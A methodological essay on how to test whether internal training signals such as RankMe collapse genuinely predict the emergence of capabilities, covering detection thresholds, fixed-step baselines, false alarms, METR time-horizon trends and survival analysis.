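The most useful check on a precursor rate is to loosen the detection rule. Anything that counts as a precursor at the lowest θ and shortest window that a researcher could defend also counts as one under every stricter rule that detects the event, so checking that one rule is enough for the whole range. In *Idealizations and Partitions* (2021), Fuller and Schulz make a similar argument about models. They say robustness analysis can confirm a hypothesis when the models' simplifications together cover the space of possibilities in the right way, which they sometimes do.

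For Billa's hard tasks, the informative row is θ = 0.3 with a window of three checkpoints, where all 12 events on the four smaller models had a precursor. The table doesn't include lower values of θ or shorter windows, so it doesn't establish whether the collapse precedes the onset of learning.

It may not always do so. The early version of the study used θ = 0.1 with a window of five, and reported a precursor rate of 25% for the 25.2-million-parameter model. If that rate covers the same eight tasks as the later table, only two tasks had a precursor, so at least one of the three hard tasks had none. This evidence is weak because the two versions differ in more than the rule, but it comes from the region that the later table omits.

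The order in which tasks emerge can also change with θ. On a logistic curve, task A emerges at t_A + s_A ln(θ/(1 − θ)), where t_A is the step at which accuracy passes 0.5 and s_A is how gradual the learning is. Setting this equal to the same expression for task B shows that the two tasks swap places where

ln(θ/(1 − θ)) = (t_B − t_A)/(s_A − s_B).

Suppose A passes 0.5 at step 5,000 with s = 1,000, and B passes it at step 5,500 with s = 200. Their order reverses at θ = 0.65, so A emerges first at a threshold of 0.5 and B at 0.7. If two tasks this close together keep the same order over a wide range of θ, one was ahead of the other throughout.

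Billa found that some pairs of tasks emerge in one order on some model sizes and in the reverse order on others, and that early RankMe values predicted the direction of the swap in only 9 of 35 cases. Some of these swaps may depend on the detection threshold θ. At level L2, for example, modular arithmetic emerges 300 steps after multiplication on the smallest model and 200 steps before it on the 25.2-million-parameter model. It would be better to test RankMe only on swaps that occur at several thresholds before concluding that it fails to predict them.

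Ratios of emergence times between models are informative for a related reason. If a larger model follows the same steadily rising learning curve as a smaller one but k times as fast, the smaller model's emergence time is k times the larger one's at every θ. Two-digit addition emerged at step 7,500 in Billa's smallest model and at step 2,600 in the 85-million model, a ratio of 2.9. If the ratio were also 2.9 at θ = 0.3 and θ = 0.7, the larger model would have been faster by the same factor at each stage. If it were 4 at the lower threshold and 2 at the higher, the larger model's advantage would come mostly from starting to learn sooner. The third version of the study lists emergence steps only for θ = 0.5, which isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

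Dividing the lead time by the emergence time is of limited help, because the result still depends on the detection rule. If the internal change happens at step G and emergence at step T, the relative lead is (T − G)/T, or 1 − G/T. Because G is fixed, a stricter rule can only raise the relative lead. In the invented run with a window of three, it rises from 20% at θ = 0.3 to 50% at θ = 0.5 and 56% at θ = 0.7. If G is very early, the relative lead barely changes even when T changes a lot. A signal that appears a tenth of the way to emergence has a relative lead of 90%, and halving T would only lower it to 80%.

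A stable relative lead is therefore informative in two situations. The first is when the lead holds as the rule gets looser, provided G is not so early that this is guaranteed. The second is when the lead is similar across tasks that emerge at very different times, which would mean that the internal change comes later in tasks where the capability comes later.

### Levels and trends in METR's time horizons

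METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a measurement in which the choice of threshold greatly affects the level but has little effect on the trend. AI agents attempt software tasks for which METR has measured or estimated how long a human expert would take. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it fits a logistic curve to each agent's results to predict the chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted chance is 50% and 80%. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and the agent usually takes much less than two hours.

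If h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the predicted chance of success on a task of length d is

P(d) = 1 / (1 + (d/h)^β).

The chance is 80% at a length of h/4^(1/β). *tdko's shortform*, a forum post, gives horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025. The stricter threshold shortens the horizon by a factor of 5.5, which corresponds to a β of about 0.8. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, partly because they would require many very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

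If β is the same for every model, raising the threshold from 50% to 80% divides all horizons by the same number and leaves the doubling time unchanged. METR describes the two trends as very similar. They could have differed, since newer models might have become more reliable on short tasks without managing longer ones. The similarity mainly shows that β has stayed roughly constant. It is not a second measurement of growth, because both horizons come from the same curve and the same attempts.

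The most recent levels are much higher. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from METR's November update that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Blockchain.News reports a task length of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success for Claude Mythos in May 2026. The two figures come from different models and different sets of tasks, so their ratio is not evidence about β.

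The levels are also very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in March 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the task set had too few long tasks that the model failed. By May METR had warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update added much longer tasks.

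A trend can look more robust than it is when the original and revised analyses share influential data. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. However, METR had not re-tested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so both trend lines used the same old estimates for the earliest models. Those points strongly influence the slope, which limited how much it could change. For models released since 2023, where METR had new estimates throughout, the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days. For those released since 2024, it fell from 109 to 89 days.

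*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how errors in the human times affect the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the differences between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If such an error multiplies all the human times equally, it cannot affect the doubling time, so that part of the result is true by construction. Counting failed human attempts was a better test because it raised horizons unevenly, by between 28% and 47%, which could have altered the trend. But the gap between those two figures is only a fifth of a doubling, and the horizon has doubled about nine times between GPT-4's 3.6 minutes and a 40-hour week. Over that range, even an error of a factor of 2.3 at one end would change the doubling time by only 11–15%.

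An error that grows with task length is more serious. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger experts, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. He has asked METR for the data to test this. If measured time is proportional to true time raised to the power γ, the measured doubling time is the true doubling time divided by γ. With γ = 0.9, progress would be about 10% faster than METR's chart indicates.

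In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with human time, allowing any smooth curve instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and was close to linear on that scale elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. This flat stretch may explain some of the growth between GPT-4 and the first models with one-hour horizons, but it can't explain the growth since then. Comparing 50% and 80% thresholds would not have revealed the flat stretch, because both horizons rely on the same logarithmic scale of human time.

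METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also covers work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks address a different question from the original chart, just as measuring onset addresses a different question from measuring mastery. The poor results count against extending the trend on software tasks with checkable answers to research as a whole, but they do not refute the trend itself.

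## How can a real precursor be told from an early event that precedes everything?

No choice of θ and w can show whether an early event is a real precursor, because a change that occurs in the first thousand steps of every run precedes every capability that emerges later, whether or not the two are connected. Showing this requires other comparisons, and the easiest is with another early event.

### Step 1,000 as a dummy precursor

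In all of Billa's runs, the learning rate rose to its peak over the first 1,000 steps, a phase called warm-up. Warm-up ends at step 1,000 whatever the model is about to learn, so its end doesn't indicate that the model will soon learn multiplication. Suppose we count the end of warm-up as a precursor anyway.

The clock figures below are calculated from the emergence steps that Billa lists for all three levels of addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, with θ = 0.5 and w = 3. Billa does not make this comparison. The last column gives Billa's own rates for RankMe.

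| Model size | Hard-task events after step 1,000 | Precursor rate, clock | Precursor rate, RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405K | 8 of 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8M | 9 of 9 | 100% | 100% |
| 7.4M | 9 of 9 | 100% | 100% |
| 25.2M | 8 of 9 | 89% | 89% |
| 85M | 8 of 9 | 89% | 89% |

The clock matches RankMe at all five model sizes. Its two misses are both one-digit multiplication, which the two largest models learned at steps 900 and 500. At level L2, where the collapse preceded all 18 hard-task events, the clock also scores 18 out of 18. The earliest of those capabilities emerged at step 2,600, so any event in the first 2,500 steps would score the same.

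The exact match is partly luck, since step 500 would score slightly better than RankMe and step 2,000 would score only 67–78%. But RankMe always collapses between steps 200 and 1,000, so for this test it works much like a fixed early step.

A fixed training step also reproduces Billa's finding that the precursor is visible only when a task is hard for the model. Over all six sizes, step 1,000 precedes 47 of the 52 hard-task events (90%) and 17 of the 90 easy-task events (19%). This difference is nearly automatic, since Billa sorts tasks into hard and easy by when they emerge. The comparison between internal measures has a similar weakness. On the smallest model, two other measures also preceded all eight hard-task events. The measure that preceded only three of the eight mostly reached its minimum between steps 5,700 and 9,400. Billa also trained every model size with three seeds, and the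 collapse came first in all 54 cases, but a fixed step would be just as repeatable.

The collapse may still be relevant. A network might have to compress its representations before it can learn to multiply, and a necessary first step would also come early in every run. Because of the tie, the precursor rate can't distinguish this from coincidence, but changing the length of warm-up might. Li and colleagues found that the collapse in larger language models happens while the learning rate is rising, so it may be a by-product of the schedule. If a longer warm-up moved the collapse but hardly moved emergence, the link with the capability would be hard to defend. If both moved, the result would be ambiguous, because a lower learning rate slows everything down.

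Billa's data even contain an earlier event that requires no look inside the network. When Billa dates emergence by the step at which log-probability has covered a quarter of the distance from its initial to its final value, RankMe's precursor rate for hard tasks is 0% at all five sizes. The model's outputs had therefore improved by that much by the time RankMe reached its lowest point. It follows that the quarter-way mark precedes the accuracy-based date in every case where the collapse does. (It isn't a ready-made alarm, because nobody knows the final value until training ends.)

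### The same clock on grokking

On Xu's runs, a fixed signal at step 1,000 does slightly better than the commutator defect. It comes before grokking in all 27 runs, since the fastest grokked at step 1,200, while the defect gave no warning in one run on SCAN.

Xu also fits a power law in which the lead time on SCAN grows as the grokking time to the power 1.18, and treats an exponent above one as a universal property of grokking. A clock produces this too. If the warning always came at step c, the lead for a run that groks at step t would be t − c. On logarithmic axes, the slope of that curve is

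t / (t − c),

which is greater than one for every t above c. If we replace Xu's 11 onset steps on SCAN with step 1,000 and fit the same law, the exponent is 1.21 and R² is 0.985, compared with Xu's 0.990.

A better test is whether runs with an earlier onset also grok earlier when the learning rate is the same. Xu's tables contain 17 pairs of runs with the same task and learning rate but different onset steps. The run with the earlier onset grokked earlier in nine pairs and later in eight. This is about what chance would produce, but with at most three seeds per learning rate, a weak link could easily go undetected.

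### Studying only the runs that succeed

A precursor rate covers only detected events. It estimates P(C | E), the probability of the internal change C given that the capability emerges. Someone who watches a training run needs P(E | C), the probability of emergence given that the change has happened. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(E | C) = P(C | E) × P(E) / P(C).

If the change C happens in every run, P(C | E) and P(C) are both 1, and P(E | C) equals P(E). The precursor rate is then 100%, but observing the early event E doesn't help predict whether the change will happen.

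Lawyers call the confusion of these two probabilities the prosecutor's fallacy. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) illustrates it with a California case in which an expert witness calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968 because several innocent people in a city of millions might match.

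Before an ecosystem such as a lake or a fishery tips into a different state, its fluctuations often grow larger and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. Researchers often test these warning signs on historical records of collapses. Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations under constant conditions, with nothing driving them towards collapse, and selected 266 that died out by chance. Before extinction, these populations showed the warning signs more often than an unselected group did. A chance extinction requires a quick succession of losses, and that decline by itself strengthens both warning signs. They recommend using replicates and keeping every one in the analysis. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify whole classes of systems that always show such signals but never have a critical transition.

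In Billa's study, only one capability failed to emerge in a completed run, the hardest multiplication level on the smallest model. Billa found the collapse in all tasks at all model sizes, so it presumably happened there too. That would make it a false alarm in the only case where one was possible.

In a second case, RankMe collapsed at step 32 on logical deduction prompts in both the 2.8-billion and the 410-million-parameter Pythia models, to 7.8 and 6.8 dimensions respectively. The larger model reached 50% accuracy at the end of training, and Billa counts the collapse as a precursor with a gap of about 49,000 steps. The smaller model never got above 28%, despite a similar collapse at the same step. Billa concludes that RankMe indicates whether a capability will emerge but not when it will emerge relative to others. These two cases are evidence against the first part of that conclusion.

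The event rule also affects false alarms. Raising θ from 0.3 to 0.4 removes this multiplication event, so the collapse that counted as its precursor becomes a false alarm. A stricter rule can therefore raise both the precursor rate and the false-alarm rate.

### False alarms before grokking

Several studies from 2026 look for early warnings of grokking, and they differ a good deal in how they treat runs that never grok.

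In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) track a close relative of RankMe, the entropy of the eigenvalue shares scaled to lie between 0 and 1. On modular addition, a drop of more than 0.05 within five evaluations came before grokking in all 10 runs, by 1,020 steps on average. With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the precursor rate extends down to 69%. The entropy also collapsed in multilayer perceptrons, a simpler type of network, that never grokked. Truong and colleagues report this and call the collapse necessary but not sufficient. On a second task, which involves combining permutations, their rule detected the collapse in time in only 5 of 10 runs, because grokking came too soon in the others for the rule's 1,000-step window.

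Xu reports no false positives in six control runs without weight decay, which favours small parameters and which these models need in order to grok. However, Xu calculates this from the number of controls that grokked, which was zero, and not from the number in which the signal appeared. The alarm rule requires the curvature signal to rise tenfold and reach at least 20. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, the signal grew 30- to 50-fold in runs that never grokked, so those runs count as false positives if the signal also reached 20.

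Wang and colleagues report false alarms as well as hits, so we can calculate how often runs with an alarm grokked. Five of their 17 test runs grokked (29%). Their most lenient alarm sounded in 16 runs, of which five grokked (31%), so it barely helps predict grokking. The rule they selected sounded in ten runs, of which four grokked (40%). If alarms and grokking were unrelated, at least four of the five grokking runs would be among those ten 28% of the time. On another set of seeds, the same rule detected no grokking and gave no false alarms. The underlying signal may be better than this rule, because in about 93% of pairs of one run that grokked and one that didn't, it gave the higher score to the run that grokked. But that figure compares whole runs, so it doesn't establish that the signal came before grokking.

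Howe analysed 466 grokking runs with less success. On algorithmic tasks, no alarm kept false alarms to 5% or less, because some runs that were blocked from grokking showed more signs of progress than successful runs did before grokking. Another internal measure initially gave 34,200 steps of warning. In a confirmation test, it gave false alarms in new runs that never grokked, and Howe found that it had mostly been detecting an experimental change to the training.

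### Changing the supposed precursor

Intervening on a candidate precursor provides evidence that timing alone cannot, because it tests whether changing the precursor changes when the model learns. On the bracket task, Xu pushed the parameters once in a direction that amplifies the commutator defect, and the model grokked at about step 1,500 instead of 2,900. Suppressing the related part of the updates delayed grokking to about step 4,500. The same push prevented grokking on SCAN and made no difference in modular arithmetic, so the defect's role seems to depend on the task.

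Truong and colleagues kept the entropy from collapsing by mixing 10% of another example's representation into each one. Average grokking time rose from 14,360 to 19,420 steps (p = 0.044). When they also kept the overall size of the parameters on its normal course, the average rose to 22,664 steps, and 2 of 30 runs did not grok. This is better evidence than the 10 out of 10 result. But mixing examples also makes the training problem itself harder, so a good control would disturb training just as much while letting the entropy fall.

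Billa's experiment freezing half of the smallest model is less helpful because the size and even the direction of the effect varied with the seed. Billa does not treat the result as reliable causal evidence.

### Runs built to fail

In Howe's main experiment, 30 small transformers learned induction from an artificial language in which stretches of text recur at varying distances. Howe deliberately trained 15 more that could not learn it. Ten of these were trained on the same language without repetition, so copying an earlier pattern was useless. The other five had only one layer, and the mechanism requires two. Howe set the alarm to trigger when the component that attends to the previous token reached a score of 0.10.

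The alarm sounded before emergence in all 30 successful runs and in none of the 15 blocked ones. An alarm based only on training time would have sounded in all 15 blocked runs. In the ten runs without repetition, the component did not form, and its score never exceeded 0.061. Howe had expected it to form anyway and cause false alarms, but in such a simple language the previous token is useful only where text repeats.

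Howe then designed a "trap" language in which the likely next token depends on both the current token and the previous one, so attending to the previous token helps a model whether or not anything repeats. The alarm sounded in all ten blocked runs in this language, between steps 650 and 4,400. A precursor rate could not have shown this because it leaves out blocked runs.

The fix was to raise the alarm only when the component and a partial improvement in copying appeared at the same evaluation. The improvement in copying alone also gave false alarms in two of ten runs. The combination gave none in the ten trap runs or the ten runs without repetition. In ten trap-language runs that did learn induction, the combination predicted the order of emergence times exactly (a rank correlation of 1.000), a median of 1,900 steps in advance.

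Zero false alarms in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%, using an exact 95% confidence interval. Across all the experiments, Howe counts 33 blocked runs without a false alarm from the appropriate alarm, which lowers the limit to 11% if every kind of blocked run has the same rate. Lowering the limit below 5% would take 72 such runs in total. But the kind of blocked run seems to matter more than the number, because the previous-token alarm gave no false alarms in 15 runs and then failed in all of another ten.

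Ordinary training settings can also supply such controls. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2026) found that induction heads, the components that do the copying, never formed in models that saw at most 16 tokens at a time, or when only 30% of the text passages contained a repeated pair of tokens.

### Does the timing match from run to run?

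The 100% precursor rate is the least informative of Howe's results, because step 5,000 also precedes induction in all 30 models. Unlike a fixed step, the time at which the previous-token component forms distinguishes runs where induction emerges early from runs where it emerges late. The rank correlation between the two times was 0.977 (95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995). The alarm based on training loss had the same correlation but gave almost no advance warning.

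The first gradual improvement in copying also comes before the jump, but its timing had a correlation of −0.03 with emergence in the same runs. This is evidence against the possibility that some seeds learn everything faster, which would make any early milestone predict any later one.

A tougher baseline than a fixed step is a forecast from the training settings. Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of updates before induction heads form is approximately

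U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences per update and C is the number of tokens per sequence. With B = 16 and C = 1,024, U is about 2,800. Predicted and observed times, measured in tokens, have a correlation of 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size makes no significant difference. A precursor that only separates one setting from another adds little to a formula that anyone can evaluate before training begins. For runs with identical settings, though, the formula gives a single number. Howe used an earlier version of it as a baseline and looked at the differences that remain between seeds.

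Howe used the alarm to forecast that induction would emerge 825 to 1,125 steps later. The forecast was right for all 15 seeds not used for calibration. Howe then tested the unchanged rule on two new sets of ten runs. It was right in all ten runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in nine of the ten with a new language. None of the six blocked runs in these tests set off the alarm.

The gap between the alarm and emergence did not stay fixed under other changes. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size lengthened it by a factor of about 2.3. Over 80 runs, the ratio of alarm time to emergence time stayed roughly constant, with a median of 0.843. Howe noticed this only after the fact, so a third blind test followed, which forecast emergence at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. All five runs, at a new learning rate, fell within that range. This test was easier than the first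 two because the forecast range was wider. For an alarm at step 5,500, it spans 1,375 steps instead of 300. Howe has no tested explanation for the ratio.

Howe used only one event rule, so these leads and correlations apply only to an advantage of 2 nats on repeated sequences at two consecutive evaluations. A stricter rule could not have made any of the 30 alarms late, but a looser one could have. Changing the rule would probably have little effect, since induction appears abruptly in these models, but nobody has checked.

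The study has other limits, most of which Howe states. It covers one capability in two-layer models that learned artificial languages, and each blind test changed only one or two settings. Emergence times varied between seeds by a factor of 1.31, barely above the minimum of 1.3 that Howe had set in advance. The component also formed before induction in seven public training runs from the Pythia and OLMo families, but with only one run per setting, they can't rule out an early event that precedes everything. Developers of the largest models also have only a single run, with no blocked copies of it, and most of the capabilities that worry them have no known precursor.

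### Counting the time an alarm is on

An alarm that turns on at the first step and stays on misses no events. Earthquake researchers have long dealt with this problem, since a permanent warning would "predict" every earthquake. They use the error diagram, or Molchan diagram, which Molchan (2008), in *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction*, defines by the share of earthquakes the alarm misses, n, and the share of time it is on, τ. An alarm that is on at random for 30% of the time catches 30% of earthquakes on average, so random alarms lie on the diagonal n + τ = 1 and useful alarms lie below it.

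Varying the alarm's threshold produces a curve. The area above the curve measures skill, and guessing scores 0.5 (*Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting*, 2025). *ANADEF* (2026), which presents a new earthquake alarm, also uses two simpler scores, the ratio (1 − n)/τ and the difference (1 − n) − τ. The difference is steadier, because the ratio can become enormous when the alarm is rarely on and there are few earthquakes. With five events, as in the grokking test by Wang and colleagues, n can only change in steps of 20 percentage points, so no score is very stable.

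For emergence, the diagonal is too easy to beat. On Billa's 18 hard-task events at level L2, an alarm that runs from step 1,000 until the capability emerges misses none of them and is on for 77% of the time before emergence, so n + τ is 0.77. This score requires no predictive skill, because hard tasks take more than 1,000 steps to emerge. An alarm that starts at step 2,500 also catches all 18 and is on for 42% of the time. An alarm that starts with the RankMe collapse is on for between 77% and 95% of the time.

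An alarm that switches on at a well-chosen fixed step is therefore a better reference than random guessing, even if the researcher can choose that step only in hindsight. *Aperiodicity in one-way Markov cycles and repeat times of large earthquakes* (2011) scores a similar strategy for earthquakes, which switches the alarm on a fixed time after one earthquake and off at the next. In Howe's 30 runs, a fixed-step alarm that catches every event has to start by step 5,650, when the first model learned induction. It would be on for roughly 13% of the time if emergence times average near the middle of their range. An alarm that starts 825 steps after the previous-token component forms would be on for about 2% of the time.

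The total should include time from runs in which nothing emerges, as an earthquake record includes quiet decades. A study that counts only the time before emergence leaves out the alarms that no emergence follows. In the trap language, Howe's original alarm, once on, would have stayed on until the end of training in all ten blocked runs.

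## How should the sensitivity analysis be designed and reported?

Researchers can date emergence under a new threshold or window from the accuracies of existing checkpoints, without new training. Billa's experiments took about 231 GPU-hours, while recalculating every date under another rule would take seconds. This makes a thorough analysis easy, but it also lets researchers try twenty rules and publish the one with the best precursor rate. The main safeguard is for them to look at the results only after making every decision the results could influence.

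### 1. Write down the rule and the expected directions

Before plotting any accuracy curve, the researcher should record the primary θ and w, the loosest and strictest rules worth considering, and the result that would count against the precursor. The record should also state whether each change can raise or lower the precursor rate. For a fixed set of events, a stricter rule can never lower the rate, and recording this in advance makes it harder to present an increase as a finding later.

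The internal change needs a fixed definition too. Successive versions of Billa's paper contain three definitions. Under one, a measure is a precursor if its changes correlate most strongly with later changes in accuracy and the correlation exceeds 0.3 in absolute value. The table of seven rules requires RankMe to collapse and recover before emergence, while the current version requires only that it reach its lowest point. Each definition gives a different step for the same run, so changing the definition can affect the precursor rate as much as changing θ.

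Howe committed each rule and prediction to a public code repository before running the experiment that tested it, then published a list of what failed. Four times, the results met a condition Howe had set in advance for abandoning a claim. The plan to compare alarms by rank correlation alone turned out to be a mistake, because an alarm can rank the runs perfectly even if it sounds just as the capability arrives. Readers can see that Howe added lead time to the comparison afterwards, since the original plan is on record. But the time stamps come from Howe's own repository, and an independent registry would be stronger evidence.

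A rule can also fail when applied to the data, as Howe's threshold of half the maximum did. The researcher should then report results under both the original rule and its replacement.

For public checkpoints whose accuracy curves are already known, the next best option is to choose the rule on some seeds and test it on others. Wang and colleagues did this for their grokking alarm. When a second split that reused earlier seeds gave different results, they reported the difference and did not retune the threshold on that split. If the study measures false alarms, both sets of seeds need enough runs in which nothing emerges. Howe requires at least five such runs in each set, after a threshold fitted with only one proved useless.

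### 2. Set the threshold and window for each task

The threshold θ should be set above guessing accuracy by a fixed share f of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy, so that f is comparable across tasks such as parity and addition. Noise in the test limits how small f can be. With 1,000 questions, f = 0.1 on parity gives θ = 0.55, about 3.2 standard errors above guessing. A model that only guesses would pass at least one of 206 independent tests about 15% of the time, so one checkpoint is too short a window at that threshold. At f = 0.2 the margin is 6.3 standard errors, and lucky passes are no longer a concern.

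The window should have a minimum length in training steps, so that the requirement stays comparable when checkpoints are unevenly spaced, and a minimum number of checkpoints, so that a single test can't fill the whole window. With minimums of 1,000 steps and three checkpoints, the window would still have to grow to 4,000 steps late in Billa's runs, where tests are 2,000 steps apart.

### 3. Fill the whole grid, including looser rules

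Five thresholds and three windows make 15 rules, and Billa's table covers seven of them. The other eight change both settings at once. A stricter rule cannot remove a precursor from an event it still detects, so the published counts put limits on the missing counts. The next table gives the number of precursors among the 31 events at level L3 that all seven published rules detect, with the implied limits in brackets.

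| θ | w = 3 | w = 5 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17 | (17–18) | (17–23) |
| 0.4 | 17 | (17–18) | (17–23) |
| 0.5 | 17 | 18 | 23 |
| 0.6 | 22 | (at least 22) | (at least 23) |
| 0.7 | 24 | (at least 24) | (at least 24) |

The limits at the bottom right assume that no event is lost there, but readers cannot check this from the published table. Two changes in settings that are harmless separately can lose an event when combined. In the invented run, θ = 0.7 with a window of three detects emergence, and so does θ = 0.5 with a window of five, but θ = 0.7 with a window of five misses it. An analysis that varied one setting at a time around θ = 0.5 and w = 3 would therefore report no lost events.

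Filling the 15 cells is still not enough, because the informative rules lie above the top row. The grid should extend to looser rules until the precursor rate falls or the threshold gets too close to guessing. Billa's current version does this for log-probability. It dates emergence by the step at which log-probability has covered a given share of the distance from its initial to its final value, then gives the precursor rate for hard tasks:

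| Share of the distance covered | 405K | 1.8M | 7.4M | 25.2M | 85M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 100% | 89% | 33% | 33% | 22% |
| 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% | 78% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This table is much more useful than a row of 100% rates because it shows where the RankMe minimum falls on the learning curve. In the smallest model, the minimum always falls between the 25% and 50% marks. In the 85-million-parameter model, it comes after the 50% mark in most cases and after the 75% mark in about a fifth of them, when accuracy is typically already between 30% and 65%. The larger models are further along in learning when RankMe reaches its minimum. This is hard to see with the accuracy rule, which gives precursor rates of at least 89% at every size.

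A reasonable grid for accuracy would use f values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and windows of one checkpoint, 1,000 steps and 3,000 steps. For tasks with a high guessing level, the researcher should leave out the one-checkpoint window at f = 0.1 and report the omission.

### 4. Hold the events fixed, then show the lost ones

The analysis should report two precursor rates for each rule. The first uses only the events that every rule in the grid detects, so any difference between rules comes from the dates. On Billa's smallest model, this removes the fall in the rate between θ = 0.3 and θ = 0.4, which came entirely from the lost multiplication event. For the seven events detected at both thresholds, the rate is 5/7 under either rule.

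The fixed set leaves out capabilities models learn late or incompletely, which are often the most interesting. The second rate therefore uses every event the rule detects, with the lost events listed by name and cause. An event may be lost because the capability appeared too close to the end of training, levelled off below θ, or kept dipping below it. These causes have different remedies, and only the first calls for a longer run.

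Lost events also allow a worst-case calculation. With longer training, the lost multiplication event might have passed θ = 0.4, and an internal change that had already happened would then have come first. Counting this case as a precursor gives 6/8 (75%), and counting it as a non-precursor gives 5/8 (63%). A conclusion that holds at both values doesn't depend on the lost event.

*The contributions of entorhinal cortex and hippocampus to error driven learning*, a study in which animals learned to associate locations with scenes, uses a strict rule to decide whether an animal learned (at least seven correct responses in a row) and a separate, looser rule to decide when. A study of emergence could likewise count a capability only if the model finishes at f = 0.7, then date it at f = 0.2. This would exclude lucky streaks in runs that never learn, without making every date late.

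### 5. Allow for gaps between checkpoints and for unfinished runs

Tests locate emergence only to the interval between two checkpoints, so its date is interval-censored. The date of the internal change is too. Suppose accuracy is below θ at step 600 and first reaches it at step 700, while RankMe, measured at steps 400, 600 and 800, is lowest at step 600. The true minimum could be anywhere from step 400 to step 800, so the order of the two events is unknown. The usual comparison would still count the RankMe minimum as a precursor with a lead of 100 steps.

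Researchers should sort events into three groups: those where the change certainly came first, those where it certainly came second, and those where the intervals overlap. A study might report 30 events in the first group, eight in the second and 12 in the third, which puts the precursor rate between 60% and 84%. If that range is too wide to be useful, the researcher needs more checkpoints around the change, because no choice of θ will narrow it.

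Runs that end before the capability emerges are right-censored: the emergence time is later than the last checkpoint, if it exists at all. Dropping these runs makes learning look faster than it was. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, keeps them in for as long as they were under observation. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of runs that have not yet learned the task by step t is

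S(t) = Π (1 − d(i)/n(i)),

where the product covers every step up to t at which some run learned the task, d(i) is the number that learned it at that step, and n(i) is the number of runs that were still training without it just before. These are the figures for the hardest multiplication level in Billa's current version:

| Step | Models still in the count | What happened | Share that had not learned it |
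|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 6 | training of the 151M model stopped | 1.00 |
| 43,000 | 5 | the 85M model learned it | 0.80 |
| 43,500 | 4 | the 25.2M model learned it | 0.60 |
| 54,000 | 3 | the 1.8M model learned it | 0.40 |
| 56,000 | 2 | the 7.4M model learned it | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 1 | training of the 405K model ended | 0.20 |

The estimated median is step 54,000, where the share drops below one half. Using only the four models that succeeded would give 48,750. The method assumes that runs which stopped early would have behaved like the others. This is plausible when the budget ran out, but false when someone stopped a run because it looked hopeless. Six models of different sizes are not a sample from one population, so this example only illustrates the arithmetic. A real analysis would use many seeds of one model. Turnbull's estimator extends the method to dates known only to fall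 within an interval.

Survival analysis also offers a better question than "did the change come first?". A Cox model describes the rate at which runs learn the task at step t, among those that have not learned it yet:

h(t) = h0(t) × exp(β x(t)).

Here x(t) is 0 before the internal change and 1 afterwards, and h0(t) is the rate of learning for runs without the change. At each step, the model compares runs that have had the change with runs that have not. If exp(β) is 3, the change triples the rate of learning at any step. A late emergence no longer counts as evidence for the precursor, because the comparison includes all the earlier steps at which the run had not yet learned.

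This analysis would fail on Billa's data. RankMe collapses in every run within the first 1,000 steps, and nearly all the hard tasks emerge later, when there are no runs without the collapse to compare with. Since the runs no longer differ in x by then, no statistical method can estimate β from them.

### 6. Match the intervals to the number of independent observations

Small counts need wide intervals. For a precursor rate p observed in n independent events, the Wilson interval is

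(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Five precursors in seven events give an interval from 36% to 92%. An exact binomial interval, which is more cautious, runs from 29% to 96%. Three in eight give a Wilson interval from 14% to 69%. Billa reports a fall from 71% on the smallest model to 38% on three larger ones, and these intervals overlap over about half of their length. The split between easy and hard tasks is better evidence for that trend than the overall rates.

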